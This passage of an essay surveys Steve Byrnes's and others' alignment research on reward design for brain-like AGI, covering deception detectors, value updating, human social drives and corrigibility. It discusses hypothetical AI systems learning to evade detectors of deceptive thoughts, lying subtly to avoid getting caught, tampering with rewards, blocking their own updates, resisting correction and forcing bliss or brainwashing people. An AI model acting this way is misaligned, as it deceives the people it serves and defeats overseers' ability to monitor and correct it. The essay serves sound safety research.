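*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead makes a learned reward model easier to read by breaking its internal activity into separate features and letting developers adjust how much each one counts. The paper reports better results than conventional reward models across a range of alignment tasks. The method could restore some of the legibility that developers lose when they replace hand-written rewards with learned ones, but the features belong to the reward model, so they don't show the agent's reasons.

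### Thoughts that the detector misses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AGI, gives the main objection in item 27 of his *List of Lethalities* (2022). Training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts encourages better thoughts, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

The software seller might start to think of the same lie as "describing the product in its best light". If the detector fired for only 5% of such thoughts, the lie would earn 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so credit assignment would favour this way of thinking. The AGI wouldn't need to intend to hide anything. The customers would be no better off, and the programmers would have lost a detector they could have used to monitor the AGI.

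Training language models against detectors has produced both honesty and evasion, depending on the set-up. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of evasion, as their probes were equally good at choosing replies whether they read the frozen model or the trained one. They think learning to deal with false claims was easier for the model than learning to fool the probes, but accept that more training could change this. Using a frozen copy also helped, because the trained model couldn't disguise its internal activity from a probe that never read it. The designers of a brain-like AGI couldn't rely on this protection if they wanted to reward the AGI's own thoughts.

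Byrnes expects some of the same pressure inside the brain. The part that produces thoughts searches for ones that bring high reward, so it also searches for ones that distort the assessors' predictions. It can't control the assessors directly. For example, Byrnes once cried when his boss yelled at him, even though he tried hard not to. But it can influence them indirectly, as when he brings on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. An AGI might find much more effective indirect methods.

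A reader of Byrnes's essay on scheming asked whether an AGI could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it could learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes partly agreed. He said his argument against behaviourist rewards also applies to at least some non-behaviourist ones, such as curiosity, and that he hoped to write more about whether it applies to the others. So when he calls non-behaviourist rewards the only hope, he is mostly expressing pessimism about the alternatives. Engineers could retrain the detector only after discovering a new way of faking sincerity, and they would also have to decide how long the assessors should keep learning.

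### Millions of concepts that keep changing

Before engineers can build a detector for deception, they need to find what deception looks like inside the AGI. Byrnes expects a world-model to contain millions of unlabelled concepts. Labelling ten million concepts at one per minute would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. Software could do much of the labelling, but people would then have to trust the software. In a 2022 episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, he said he would love people to understand an AGI's thoughts in full detail, but was pessimistic that they would.

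*The Story So Far*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes similar trouble with language models. Methods that worked on artificially simple networks failed on real ones, and teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to God. Reward code that used such a feature would reward the wrong thoughts even if the AGI never learned to evade it.

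According to the article, attempts to use these maps for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. This is partly encouraging, because a probe for one concept needs labelled examples of that concept but not a map of the whole network. Engineers might be able to reward a few important kinds of thought without understanding the rest of the network. They would still need reliable examples, which are hard to get for deception that nobody has noticed.

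A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after its release, so a detector could go out of date, like a frozen assessor. Developers could pause the AGI's learning while they retested the detector, but a company that did this every few weeks might lose out to less careful competitors.

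## Should the reward go on reshaping the agent's values?

A brain-like AGI would keep learning facts, and its rewards would keep changing what it wants. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact but gains no new desire, while someone who tries a hobby and enjoys it wants to do it again. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers whether developers could stop some or all of the changes to the AGI's desires. He rules out stopping it from learning about the world, because it would then get nothing important done.

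Each update brings the agent's values closer to the reward function, including its flaws. Byrnes calls too much updating over-sculpting, and expects it to end in specification gaming because the rewards make the agent's values worse. Too little updating is under-sculpting, and the failure on this view is goal misgeneralization. The agent's values then depend on what it happened to learn first, and it has to apply them to new situations without correction.

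The two terms suggest that an intermediate amount of updating would be safe. A commenter on the essay objects that an AGI could have both problems at once. For example, it might have learned every loophole in the rewards it gets often, and still have untested values about things it has never encountered.

### Stopping everything at a set time

The simplest plan is to set the learning rate for the AGI's values to zero after a certain date. This is similar to early stopping in machine learning. In the textbook account, a network learns the broad pattern in its data before it learns the noise, so engineers stop training in between. An AGI might likewise learn what its designers meant before it learns the loopholes in the reward function.

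This could work for the AGI that sells software. Its crude lies earn an average reward of −4 and its subtle lies 0.8. If it tells only crude lies at first, it may learn a value of −4 for lying in general and so rate subtle lies at −4 too. If developers stopped the updates at this point, the agent would dislike all lies. If they let the updates continue and the agent sometimes told a subtle lie, it would learn to make an exception for them.

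In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model against one of the small models, the score from the large reward model rose at first and then fell. Stopping at the peak would have given the best result, but they could locate the peak only because they had the large model to compare against, and nobody has a perfect judge of an AGI's values to use in the same way.

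Byrnes thinks stopping everything at once is too crude, because the AGI may not learn the intended value first. When someone catches a lie, they get annoyed, and the AGI can see this immediately. He is "pretty sure" that it would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading". If the software seller first learns that annoyed customers are bad, it will have no objection to subtle lies from the first update onward, so no stopping time will help.

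Developers of language models also use a penalty that keeps a model close to behaviour people have approved. Byrnes considers this a separate matter because it restrains behaviour, not desires, and the two can differ. For instance, he wants to visit Paris but has never been. He also expects an AGI to need strategies nobody has seen before, which such a penalty would discourage.

### Blocking some updates and allowing others

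Developers could instead let most values keep changing and protect a few. Byrnes's plan to give the concept of human flourishing a very high value would need something like this. The code would keep that value from fading and any other value from growing to a similar size. The AGI could still pick up useful habits, as long as they stayed too weak to outweigh its main goal.

Designers might also block any update that would teach the AGI to like tampering with its reward. Suppose the AGI assigns a value of 1 to honest work and 0 to tampering, then tampers once by accident and gets a reward of 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of tampering rises to 10, and the AGI now prefers tampering to honest work. Code could prevent this by holding back the update until someone had inspected it. Byrnes mentions a similar device, a button for pausing, inspecting and rolling back updates before they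 take effect, though in his example the AGI builds it for itself.

Such a block can only preserve a dislike of tampering that the AGI already has. If the AGI likes the idea of tampering, it may disable the block as part of its plan. The opposite approach, correcting the AGI's values after it misbehaves, has a similar weakness. As Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design*, an update that arrives after the AGI has copied itself onto the internet is too late.

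An AGI could also block updates itself, perhaps by changing its own learning rates, for the same reason that the cancer-curing AGI resisted its programmer. Byrnes doesn't think this resistance is inevitable, since many people are happy with how their desires have changed over the decades and think of themselves as older and wiser. A commenter doubts that this tells us much about a superhuman AGI, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

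### Learning only when a person is there

A third option is to let a predictor learn only when reliable evidence is available. Byrnes thinks the brain does this (*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, 2024). Suppose a spider appears while someone is daydreaming. As with the punch in the back, Byrnes thinks attention moves to the spider before the brain assigns credit. He also thinks the predictor of fright learns only while attention is on what the eyes can see. During a daydream, the predictor still responds to thoughts but learns little or nothing.

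The brain's learned person-detector works the same way, on his account, and updates only while innate circuits detect a face, a voice or a touch. In symbols:

p ← p + αg(t − p)

Here p is the predictor's output for a particular thought, t is 1 if the innate circuits detect a person and 0 if they don't, and α is the learning rate, say 0.1. The gate g is 1 when a person is there and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone has seen a friend regularly for years, which has brought p to 1 for thoughts of her, and the friend then moves abroad. Now t is 0 whenever that person thinks of her. Without the gate, twenty such thoughts would reduce p to about 0.12, and the brain would soon stop treating her as a person. With the gate, p stays at 1 and her troubles still matter. A working gate would also have to open sometimes when nobody is present.

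Byrnes feels "pretty good" about this part of his theory but doesn't know how the brain would do it. The brainstem might set the error signal to zero, or a chemical such as acetylcholine might control the learning rate. Or imagined scenes might produce weaker activity in the cortex and therefore less learning. The gosling's imprinting provides some support, but ending a learning period once is much simpler than switching learning on and off all day.

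### A button that harms aliens

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show what the gate might do for morality. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button that would spare 100,000 people HIV but slightly annoy one alien with a speck of dust. The alien lives so far away that no signal could ever pass between it and Byrnes. He presses the button, though nobody will ever know. Omega comes back every day with a worse offer. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse, and he refuses to press it.

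Byrnes compares this to the AGI that gets away with small violations in training and comes to want larger ones. He also got away with pressing the button on the first day, but he says he doesn't learn the same lesson because his innate drives produce a negative reward when he thinks about the aliens' suffering. That negative reward is as real to him as a stubbed toe. The AGI's behaviourist reward function gives it a negative reward only if someone catches it.

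The aliens have no faces and speak in gurgles, so they would never have triggered his innate person-detecting circuits. His concern for them must come from a predictor trained on human beings. If that predictor kept learning while no person was there, it would learn to ignore the aliens, so presumably it stops learning at those times. In 2025 Byrnes gave this as part of the reason most people don't gradually learn to betray their absent friends.

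One commenter suspects that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and thinks most people behave well largely because they depend on others and expect to be caught if they don't. Another points out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, although many saw its victims every day. Byrnes accepts that indifference is common and regards it as the default, like most people's indifference to whether a tree has an odd number of leaves. He says he only needs some people who would refuse to press the button. Such people are enough to show that kindness toward unseen strangers is possible, but they don't show that the gate is responsible for it.

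### Phobias are under-sculpted too

Byrnes later decided that he had overstated the gate's importance. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that the important thing in the aliens example is "pointing the reward function at the right thing", which here is the belief that the aliens are happy. Pausing the updates doesn't point the reward function at that belief. He now thinks that under-sculpting by itself leads to phobias and risk aversion.

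A phobia shows how this happens. Scott Alexander describes "trapped priors", beliefs or reactions that stay the same no matter how much evidence a person sees. Byrnes explains some of them with the same kind of predictor. If the thought of a spider makes someone's heart race, the predictor has caused the reaction it predicted. In the equation above, t then equals p, so the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing. The person can meet thousands of harmless garden spiders and stay just as afraid, unless carefully planned exposure therapy breaks the loop.

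A gate therefore preserves bad lessons as well as good ones. If the software seller has learned to dread getting caught and its developers freeze that reaction, they will have an agent that lies cautiously. Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI with a strong aversion to getting caught would wait for a really good plan.

### Early lessons and old concepts

If the reward stops updating the agent's values, the order of learning matters more. An agent that learned to value honesty before it learned to flatter people might stay honest, while another with the same code but a different random starting point might end up a flatterer. Byrnes calls this path-dependence and considers it the smaller danger of under-sculpting. An over-sculpted agent is at least easier to reason about, because people can read the reward function and look for strategies that would score well.

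He thinks human personality depends surprisingly little on early lessons. In the comments on the 2025 essay, he cites evidence that identical twins raised by different families in the same country are about as similar in personality as twins raised together. He infers that people mostly keep learning from their current surroundings, just as a mouse stops caring about the smell of cheese once it no longer leads to food. But he accepts that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had spent his whole life among the Yanomami of the Amazon would probably have had quite different goals.

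Unlearning is also less complete than the mouse example suggests. A rat that learns to fear a tone in one cage and loses the fear in a second cage will often fear the tone again when it returns to the first, an effect psychologists call renewal. The learning rule from the coin game can produce the same effect. Suppose the tone has a value of −1 and neither cage has any value. In the second cage the tone comes without a shock, so the values of the tone and that cage rise together until they reach −0.5 and 0.5 and cancel out. Back in the first cage, nothing cancels the tone's remaining value of −0.5. Similarly, if developers corrected an AGI only in their laboratory, the old value might come back elsewhere.

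Byrnes thinks stretching old concepts to new situations is a much larger danger than path-dependence. Suppose an AGI values helpfulness and wonders whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. The plan fits only some of what it associates with helpfulness. An AGI without human feelings to consult might choose almost at random. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that it doesn't value, and end up indifferent.

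He suspects people underestimate this problem because of an illusion. Words like "flourishing" and "helpfulness" partly just mean "good". When people decide whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they are really asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept always seems to give the right answer. The AGI would have the concept but not the human reactions behind it.

Several commenters replied that Anthropic's Claude models already judge unfamiliar moral questions well. Byrnes answers that those questions may not be truly unfamiliar, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He adds that a brain-like AGI wouldn't learn by imitating human text. He also told one commenter that he may have been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong". Researchers disagree about how much harm a stretched concept would do. Some expect human extinction, and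 others expect gradual mistakes or a good future that could have been better. Byrnes leans toward the first view but admits he has no crisp argument for it.

### Two dilemmas

In the 2026 essay, Byrnes reduces these problems to two dilemmas. The first concerns visceral reactions, the AGI's immediate sense that something is good, bad, honest or dishonest, which are trained on labels supplied by some system. If the AGI keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually invent technologies or enter situations where the labels no longer match what people intended, and it will learn the wrong reactions, as Goodhart's law predicts. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they used to.

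The second dilemma is about value drift. If developers don't lock in any values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what the AGI will want after great changes in technology and knowledge. If they do lock some in, they rule out moral progress on those questions, and the system may fail when the world changes.

Byrnes finds all four branches intuitively unacceptable. He describes repeatedly rejecting one approach because of the first branch and the next because of the second, until no solution seemed possible. He now thinks this was a mistake, because human society also faces both dilemmas and would face them even if AGI were impossible.

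If he has to choose, he mostly favours letting the reward continue to update the AGI's values over locking them in, which is how people already live. He also hopes that an AGI would use foresight to protect the values that mattered to it, so that its code would have to do less to protect them. This hope depends on the AGI having good values by the time it can plan that far ahead.

A commenter on *Reward Function Design* would accept the first branch completely and have the AGI maximize a carefully designed reward, with no under-sculpting. Byrnes replied that the AGI's values could still generalize wrongly before it came to maximize that reward. He added that someone who could write the right motivation perfectly in code might as well put it directly into the planner and delete the reinforcement learning.

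Developers could postpone part of the problem by having the AGI study questions and talk to people before anyone used its inventions. Its labels would then have to apply to fewer new technologies. But Byrnes thinks that rigorous philosophy alone could severely disrupt the AGI's concepts.

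## Could human social drives be written into the reward code?

If rewards will shape an AGI's values for as long as it runs, designers would like a reward function that has already made some people kind. Byrnes thinks most human brains contain one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he reasons that if people can do things that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs can too, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever anyone builds.

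Human kindness proves that something about people can produce kindness, but it is weaker evidence about the reward function's role, because kind people also have human bodies, parents and neighbours. It is also little evidence of how an agent vastly more powerful than everyone around it would behave, since no person has ever been in that position. And engineers can't copy the brain's reward function until someone works out what it is, which Byrnes has been trying to do since 2019.

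### From a face to a feeling

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a circuit that lets one person's feelings become another person's reward. Suppose Zoe, a tyrannical boss, walks up to an employee's desk. The employee's innate circuits detect a person and switch on a signal in his steering subsystem that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" (member of the same species) flag. A learned predictor can switch on the same flag when he is only thinking about her.

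The flag makes the employee's brain briefly stop attending to his own body. Normally the cortex's model of how he feels has to fit the signals from his heart, gut and skin. For a fraction of a second, it instead settles into whatever fits the rest of his thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she looks stressed, his concept of stress becomes active. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, but admits that the name may overstate what happens. It requires only a learned association between how she looks and a feeling he has had himself, so he doesn't have to imagine being her.

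One of his thought assessors learned to recognise stress from his own stress, at times when he was attending to his body. It now responds to Zoe's stress as well. Another has learned from sights and sounds that meetings with Zoe make him tense. The steering subsystem therefore gets separate signals for how the meeting feels to him and how Zoe seems to feel.

On this account, social drives can respond only to what someone seems to feel, not directly to what she sees or thinks. If the employee works out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, his steering subsystem can't use that information, because it has signals for things like pain and arousal but none for saxophones.

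Byrnes draws the last step as a diagram. As a formula, it is roughly

r = c × f × a × p

Here c is 1 when the flag is on and 0 when it is off, and p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems. The steering subsystem also keeps a friend-or-enemy setting, f, which is positive for friends and negative for enemies. The last factor, a, is the spike in arousal on noticing the person, and it tracks how much seems to be at stake.

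Suppose a man is equally friendly with his neighbour and his boss, so f is 1 for both, but a is 0.2 for the neighbour and 0.8 for the boss. If both look disappointed, so that p is −1, he gets a reward of −0.2 from the neighbour's disappointment and −0.8 from the boss's. If he came to see the boss as an enemy, so that f was −1, her disappointment would give him a reward of +0.8.

### Sympathy, approval and their opposites

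In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four groups, based on whether the other person seems like a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you at the time.

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to like and admire one |
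| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights |

Sympathy Reward is positive when someone believes that a friend feels pleasure and negative when they believe that the friend is suffering. Through credit assignment, the thought of the friend suffering comes to seem bad, and plans to end the suffering come to seem good. Byrnes thinks this also supports general moral principles. When people consider whether to prevent all suffering, some thoughts appeal to them more than others, which he largely attributes to Sympathy Reward.

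Approval Reward comes from the same circuit. When Zoe makes eye contact with someone, or says "hey" to get his attention, she is thinking about him just when his circuit responds most strongly. Zoe feeling good while thinking about him therefore comes to predict reward, so he starts to want her to like him, give him credit and see him following the rules.

He can also get a faint version of this reward by imagining her reaction. Byrnes guesses that people may do this 10,000 times a day, and that the result is what we call pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud to wear them even when he is alone.

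In Byrnes's account, one circuit produces both drives, yet compassionate people often aren't the ones who most want admiration. He explains this with the example of a woman called Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit mostly fires when someone is thinking about her, so she learns to want admiration more than other people's happiness. He thinks many autistic people have the opposite pattern, because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. The account also predicts, though he hasn't checked, that people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion.

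A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that approval can keep people enforcing a norm but doesn't explain why they started. Sympathy could explain norms against hurting people, but people also punish harmless offences such as unfashionable clothes. Byrnes replied with a two-step model in which social patterns first arise for non-social reasons.

Byrnes would leave Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward out of an AGI, most simply by fixing f at a positive value so that nobody ever counted as an enemy. He isn't worried that such an AGI would fail to stand up to bullies, because it could do so out of sympathy for their victims. A harder problem is that the circuit relies on feelings the observer has had to detect those feelings in other people. An AGI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in others, so Byrnes accepts that designers may need to include a very small amount of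 spite, perhaps only during training.

### Cell groups in the mouse hypothalamus

The best evidence that small innate circuits can drive social behaviour comes from rodents. In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to activate cells in part of the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. The mice then attacked females and castrated males, which they normally leave alone, and even an inflated glove. Silencing cells in the same area suppressed fighting.

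Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. In a 2014 study, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated cells that make the molecule galanin in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, of such males. The males stopped attacking pups and groomed them. Killing these cells made both males and females worse at caring for pups.

In 2025 Ding Liu, Dulac and colleagues reported two more groups of cells in the same region. One was active while a mouse was isolated and the other when it rejoined other mice, much as separate cells control hunger and fullness. The mice needed touch to satisfy their desire for company. Byrnes cites this work to support his view that loneliness has its own circuit.

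These experiments support the idea that the steering subsystem contains social mechanisms, though these can be crude enough that a mouse attacks a glove. Byrnes's best guess is that the "thinking of a conspecific" flag is also in the medial preoptic area. But the researchers didn't test whether a mouse simulates another mouse's feelings or gets a reward from them.

Experiments on helping come a little closer. Byrnes cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), whose rats chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helped another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), whose rats freed a trapped rat only if they were friendly towards it. Bartal's rats helped strangers of a strain they had lived with but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain, which fits a friend-or-enemy setting that depends on experience. Byrnes accepts that the rats may not simulate anything, since a happy rat might make a particular squeak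 that other rats find rewarding.

Most of Byrnes's proposed circuit for human social drives is conjecture. He is very confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the shift of attention and the brief simulation. He calls the compassion circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". To test it, he suggests finding the brainstem's face detector and studying the cells it connects to, one group at a time. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help, and he thinks researchers could produce one within years.

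A commenter on *Social drives 1* listed everyday feelings that seem not to fit its model, such as envy of a friend's prize, admiration for a rival, and guilt about something nobody will ever discover. Byrnes had an answer for each; for example, he thinks a rival can switch from enemy to friend within a second or two, depending on which of the rival's qualities we think about. The commenter replied that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went, and proposed experiments, including measuring face muscles while people read alternating reasons to admire and condemn the same person. Byrnes doubted the experiments would settle much, because he could imagine explaining either result. That may be a fair comment on psychology experiments, but it also weakens his own case, because if the model can explain either result, its fit with everyday life isn't strong evidence for it.

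### What an engineer would have to supply

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists three things an AGI would need. The first is a set of concepts for human emotions, with labels that the reward code can use. The AGI could have human-like emotions itself and learn the labels from its own feelings, as people do on Byrnes's account. Alternatively, programmers could find and label its learned emotion concepts, as in the plan for human flourishing. They could also write the concepts by hand, but Byrnes thinks this misses the hard part, how emotions relate to everything else in the world. He leans towards finding and labelling the learned concepts, although the labels could go out of date as the AGI learns. Nobody has a detailed model of human emotions, which would help with all three options.

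The AGI must also use these concepts when it meets or thinks about people. Byrnes sees no plausible way to ensure this except to copy the brain, by building in detectors for faces and voices that direct the AGI's attention to people and their feelings. He would probably also make attention to people rewarding in itself.

Finally, these thoughts have to trigger reward. Watching videos could train Sympathy Reward, but the people in a video aren't thinking about the AGI, so Approval Reward requires live conversation. For example, someone might ask the AGI to solve a problem and say "great!" when it did. Programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval mattered to the AGI, a kind of control that parents don't have over whom their teenagers admire.

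### Making people happy against their will

An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. The reward depends only on how people feel, so their consent doesn't affect it. Byrnes expects a powerful AGI of this kind to force bliss on everyone with drugs, or to replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure. He sees a weaker form of the same motive in people, who might be tempted to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink.

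Most people wouldn't do it, and Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, which leads people to take pride in respecting others' wishes. That is a preference about how to act while pursuing a goal. But he worries about what happens when an agent also has preferences about the result. He presents the disagreement as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, each expressing part of his own view.

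The pessimist thinks an AGI's desire for bliss will eventually prevail even if the AGI also wants to follow social norms, because it could gradually change the norms until people accepted bliss. AI safety researchers call this workaround the nearest unblocked strategy. It might happen without a plan, just as human culture drifts. The optimist replies that an AGI with enough foresight would notice the drift, and that its pride in respecting people would give it a reason not to cause it.

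The optimist also argues that Sympathy Reward must have a suitable strength. If it is extremely weak, it does nothing, and if it is extremely strong, it overrides every other motive, so some setting in between should make it useful without letting it take over. The pessimist agrees that the balance changes somewhere between the extremes, but replies that this doesn't prove there is a safe range. Any sympathy strong enough to affect the AGI's plans might also be strong enough to erode norms over a century. Byrnes concludes that the problem could well happen but isn't inevitable in principle.

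### Who counts

Sympathy also has to apply to the right beings. An AGI whose person-detectors responded too narrowly might care no more about people than most people care about bacteria. If they responded too broadly, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes considers Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA, a real case of misplaced sympathy.

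People's circles of concern vary with culture. For example, Byrnes speculates that before about 1300–800 BC, realistic images often seemed alive to people in the Near East. The Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other statues. Byrnes would aim an AGI's detectors at people rather than animals, and trust that people would want the AGI to treat animals well.

Accurate detectors wouldn't remove the AGI's incentive to ignore suffering. Helping a suffering friend ends the negative reward, but so does looking away, which usually takes less effort. *Social drives 1* describes how people can also escape the feeling by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, is doing fine, or isn't quite a person.

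Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to other people's misery. He thinks part of the answer is pride in being compassionate, and another part is anxiety, which makes some things hard to ignore. An AGI might have much better control over its attention than people do, and its designers might well leave out anxiety because they see it as an unpleasant flaw. They could then end up with an agent that finds human misery upsetting and has learned never to think about it.

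### Would approval still work on an agent nobody could punish?

People can usually catch and shame each other, but a superintelligent AGI might be able to lie with no realistic chance of discovery. Byrnes's pessimist thinks its desire for approval would then no longer restrain it. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but only because that could happen. An AGI that wanted admiration might also find it easier to brainwash people than to deserve their respect. It might even alter their brains so they could admire it more.

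The optimist answers that people sometimes care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes also notices that he dreads getting caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't mind, but hardly cares about annoying someone by disagreeing when he is confident he's right. He concludes that he mainly wants to live up to his image of himself as honest and correct.

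Pride of this kind would work like the penalty for deceptive thoughts in the software seller's case, because it wouldn't depend on anyone finding out. But the penalty has to last, and the pessimist doubts that it would without occasional real disapproval, since people who are isolated or have unchecked power often start to think and behave badly. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee still had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments, so his case is weak evidence about an agent that doesn't need anyone.

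A commenter questioned whether Byrnes understands his own motives, arguing that people may choose what to argue about through a subconscious calculation of status. If so, an AGI modelled on an honest person would inherit a desire for status. Byrnes replied that genes couldn't build in such a specific form of self-deception, and that people sometimes defend a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. Such cases show that pride can outweigh the desire for status, but not how often it does or whether it would in an agent without peers.

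Byrnes concludes that some virtues could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires its pride in the right way.

### Two ways to become proud of something

Suppose Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur. He might do so because people he admires love wine, and talking about it wins their approval. Byrnes calls this "person-first". Or Bob might start by loving the taste, then warm to other wine enthusiasts, imagine their approval, and become proud of his own knowledge. Byrnes calls this "desire-first".

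Programmers could use the person-first route to make an AGI want the approval of someone they trust, say Hugh. But Hugh might sometimes approve of honest answers and sometimes of flattering ones, so the AGI would probably learn to come across well to him, much as the software seller learned to avoid getting caught. Byrnes expects this AGI to lie and cheat for approval.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. Designers would give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. It would come to admire clear and honest thinkers, and then take pride in being one. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way, and he admits he may like the idea partly because it is familiar.

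He is less sure how the desire leads to pride. Besides admiration for fellow enthusiasts, he suspects that "cross-talk" between thoughts plays a part, in which excitement about a subject affects one's sense of how a listener feels. He used to think this relied on a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, which a clever AGI would soon correct. He now leans towards a mechanism that doesn't need the mistake, but hasn't worked out the details. He concedes that nobody who knew only about algorithms would propose such a convoluted way to make an AI honest. Part of him finds that terrifying, though he also sees it as a sign that simpler solutions may exist. Plenty of people also love to understand things and still lie, which is an obvious difficulty with the human example.

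### Kindness without a special drive

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy might arise from learning alone. If so, designers wouldn't need special reward code for it. He reasoned that an agent's world-model uses some of the same concepts for its own pain and for someone else's, so a value function that has learned to dislike the agent's own pain should dislike other people's pain too.

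Byrnes replies that the two situations are less similar than they sound, and that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, as many people do about tofu and feta. If watching someone stub a toe brings the watcher no penalty, the temporal-difference rule will gradually remove the borrowed dislike, as it removed the fear of the hidden spider. His own circuit relies on the same overlap between concepts, but it turns the overlap into a real reward and stops the assessor from learning while the feeling belongs to someone else.

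Some evidence suggests that ordinary learning can produce concern for a particular person. In a *Psychological Science* study reported by USC Dornsife, people came to care more about someone whose happiness had been linked to their own rewards. The effect lasted after the rewards stopped, which counts somewhat against a simple account in which unrewarded feelings fade. But the study also fits Byrnes's proposal that people who bring us good things come to count as friends, so it doesn't settle his disagreement with Millidge.

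A defender of Millidge's position suggested that people are nice because others respond well to it, and that the habit carries over when they move to a new city. This may explain a lot of ordinary politeness, but it gives little reason to expect an AGI to stay nice once it no longer needed anyone's goodwill.

Others connect kindness to intelligence. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that people get along by constantly simulating what others want, and that satisfying those wants, even a stranger's, already feels good. Since an AI also has to simulate people to follow instructions well, making it more capable might make it more aligned. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, argues that people have only a few simple innate drives and learn most of their social emotions.

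Byrnes has no strong opinion about how many drives there are, but he doubts that an AI needs a sense of fairness to invent a better solar cell. He points out that the strength of social drives differs enormously among sociopaths, autistic people and others, and that people in every group can be highly competent. Sociopaths are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding what people want is enough to make someone care about it.

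David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly (2017) argued that although it is usually a mistake to reason about an AGI by comparing it with people, doing so is appropriate and even crucial if the AGI copies the brain's computations. They also suggested that such an AGI may need drives towards social interaction to develop intelligence, and that these drives may also be a starting point for making it friendly. If so, developers would have a practical reason to include them. But some sociopaths are competent, which suggests that the drives needed for intelligence may not be the ones that produce kindness.

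The comparison with people also becomes less reliable with each improvement the designers make. An AGI without spite, hunger or a childhood, whose programmers had chosen whom it admired, would be unlike any human. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this needn't matter, because an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it meets. The essay grants that an AI with some long-term goals might still look for the nearest unblocked strategy. On this view, designers don't need to make an AGI resemble people for its own sake, but if it doesn't, they have less experience to help them predict what it would do.

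## Could drives that humans lack, such as deference, be written in?

A programmer can put anything she knows how to write into a reward function. She could leave out ambition and self-preservation, and add a drive that evolution has never produced, such as a wish to accept correction. Humans are poor models for a machine that its owners need to be able to correct, because people want status, resent orders, and would rarely let a stranger rewrite their desires.

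AI safety researchers call this kind of deference corrigibility. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) uses a strict definition, under which a corrigible AI doesn't stop people from switching it off or changing its goals. It repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, but never presses it or persuades anyone to press it. Paul Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an AI that tries to be helpful and to keep people in charge.

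*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an article on Astral Codex Ten, contrasts a corrigible AI with a "sovereign" one, whose values would be so good that nobody would want to correct it. The article says nobody realistically expects to build a sovereign AI on the first try. A corrigible AI could start with worse values. If it concluded that it should turn the universe into paperclips, it would ask first, and people's horror would change its mind.

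A motive that humans lack is also harder to predict. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that such motives might still be good enough, just as image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses despite making mistakes no person would make. But it says that relying on them to make a smarter-than-human AI turn down power is extremely dangerous.

Researchers have described corrigibility in many ways, but a reward function has to be a program that runs. Byrnes drew this distinction in a 2025 discussion, where he said that designing a motive usually ends in a description. He thinks that even mathematical proposals are often just descriptions. A formula may have a symbol for "the human" or "the shutdown switch" without explaining how to find either one in the agent's learned world-model.

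### Choosing the motives first

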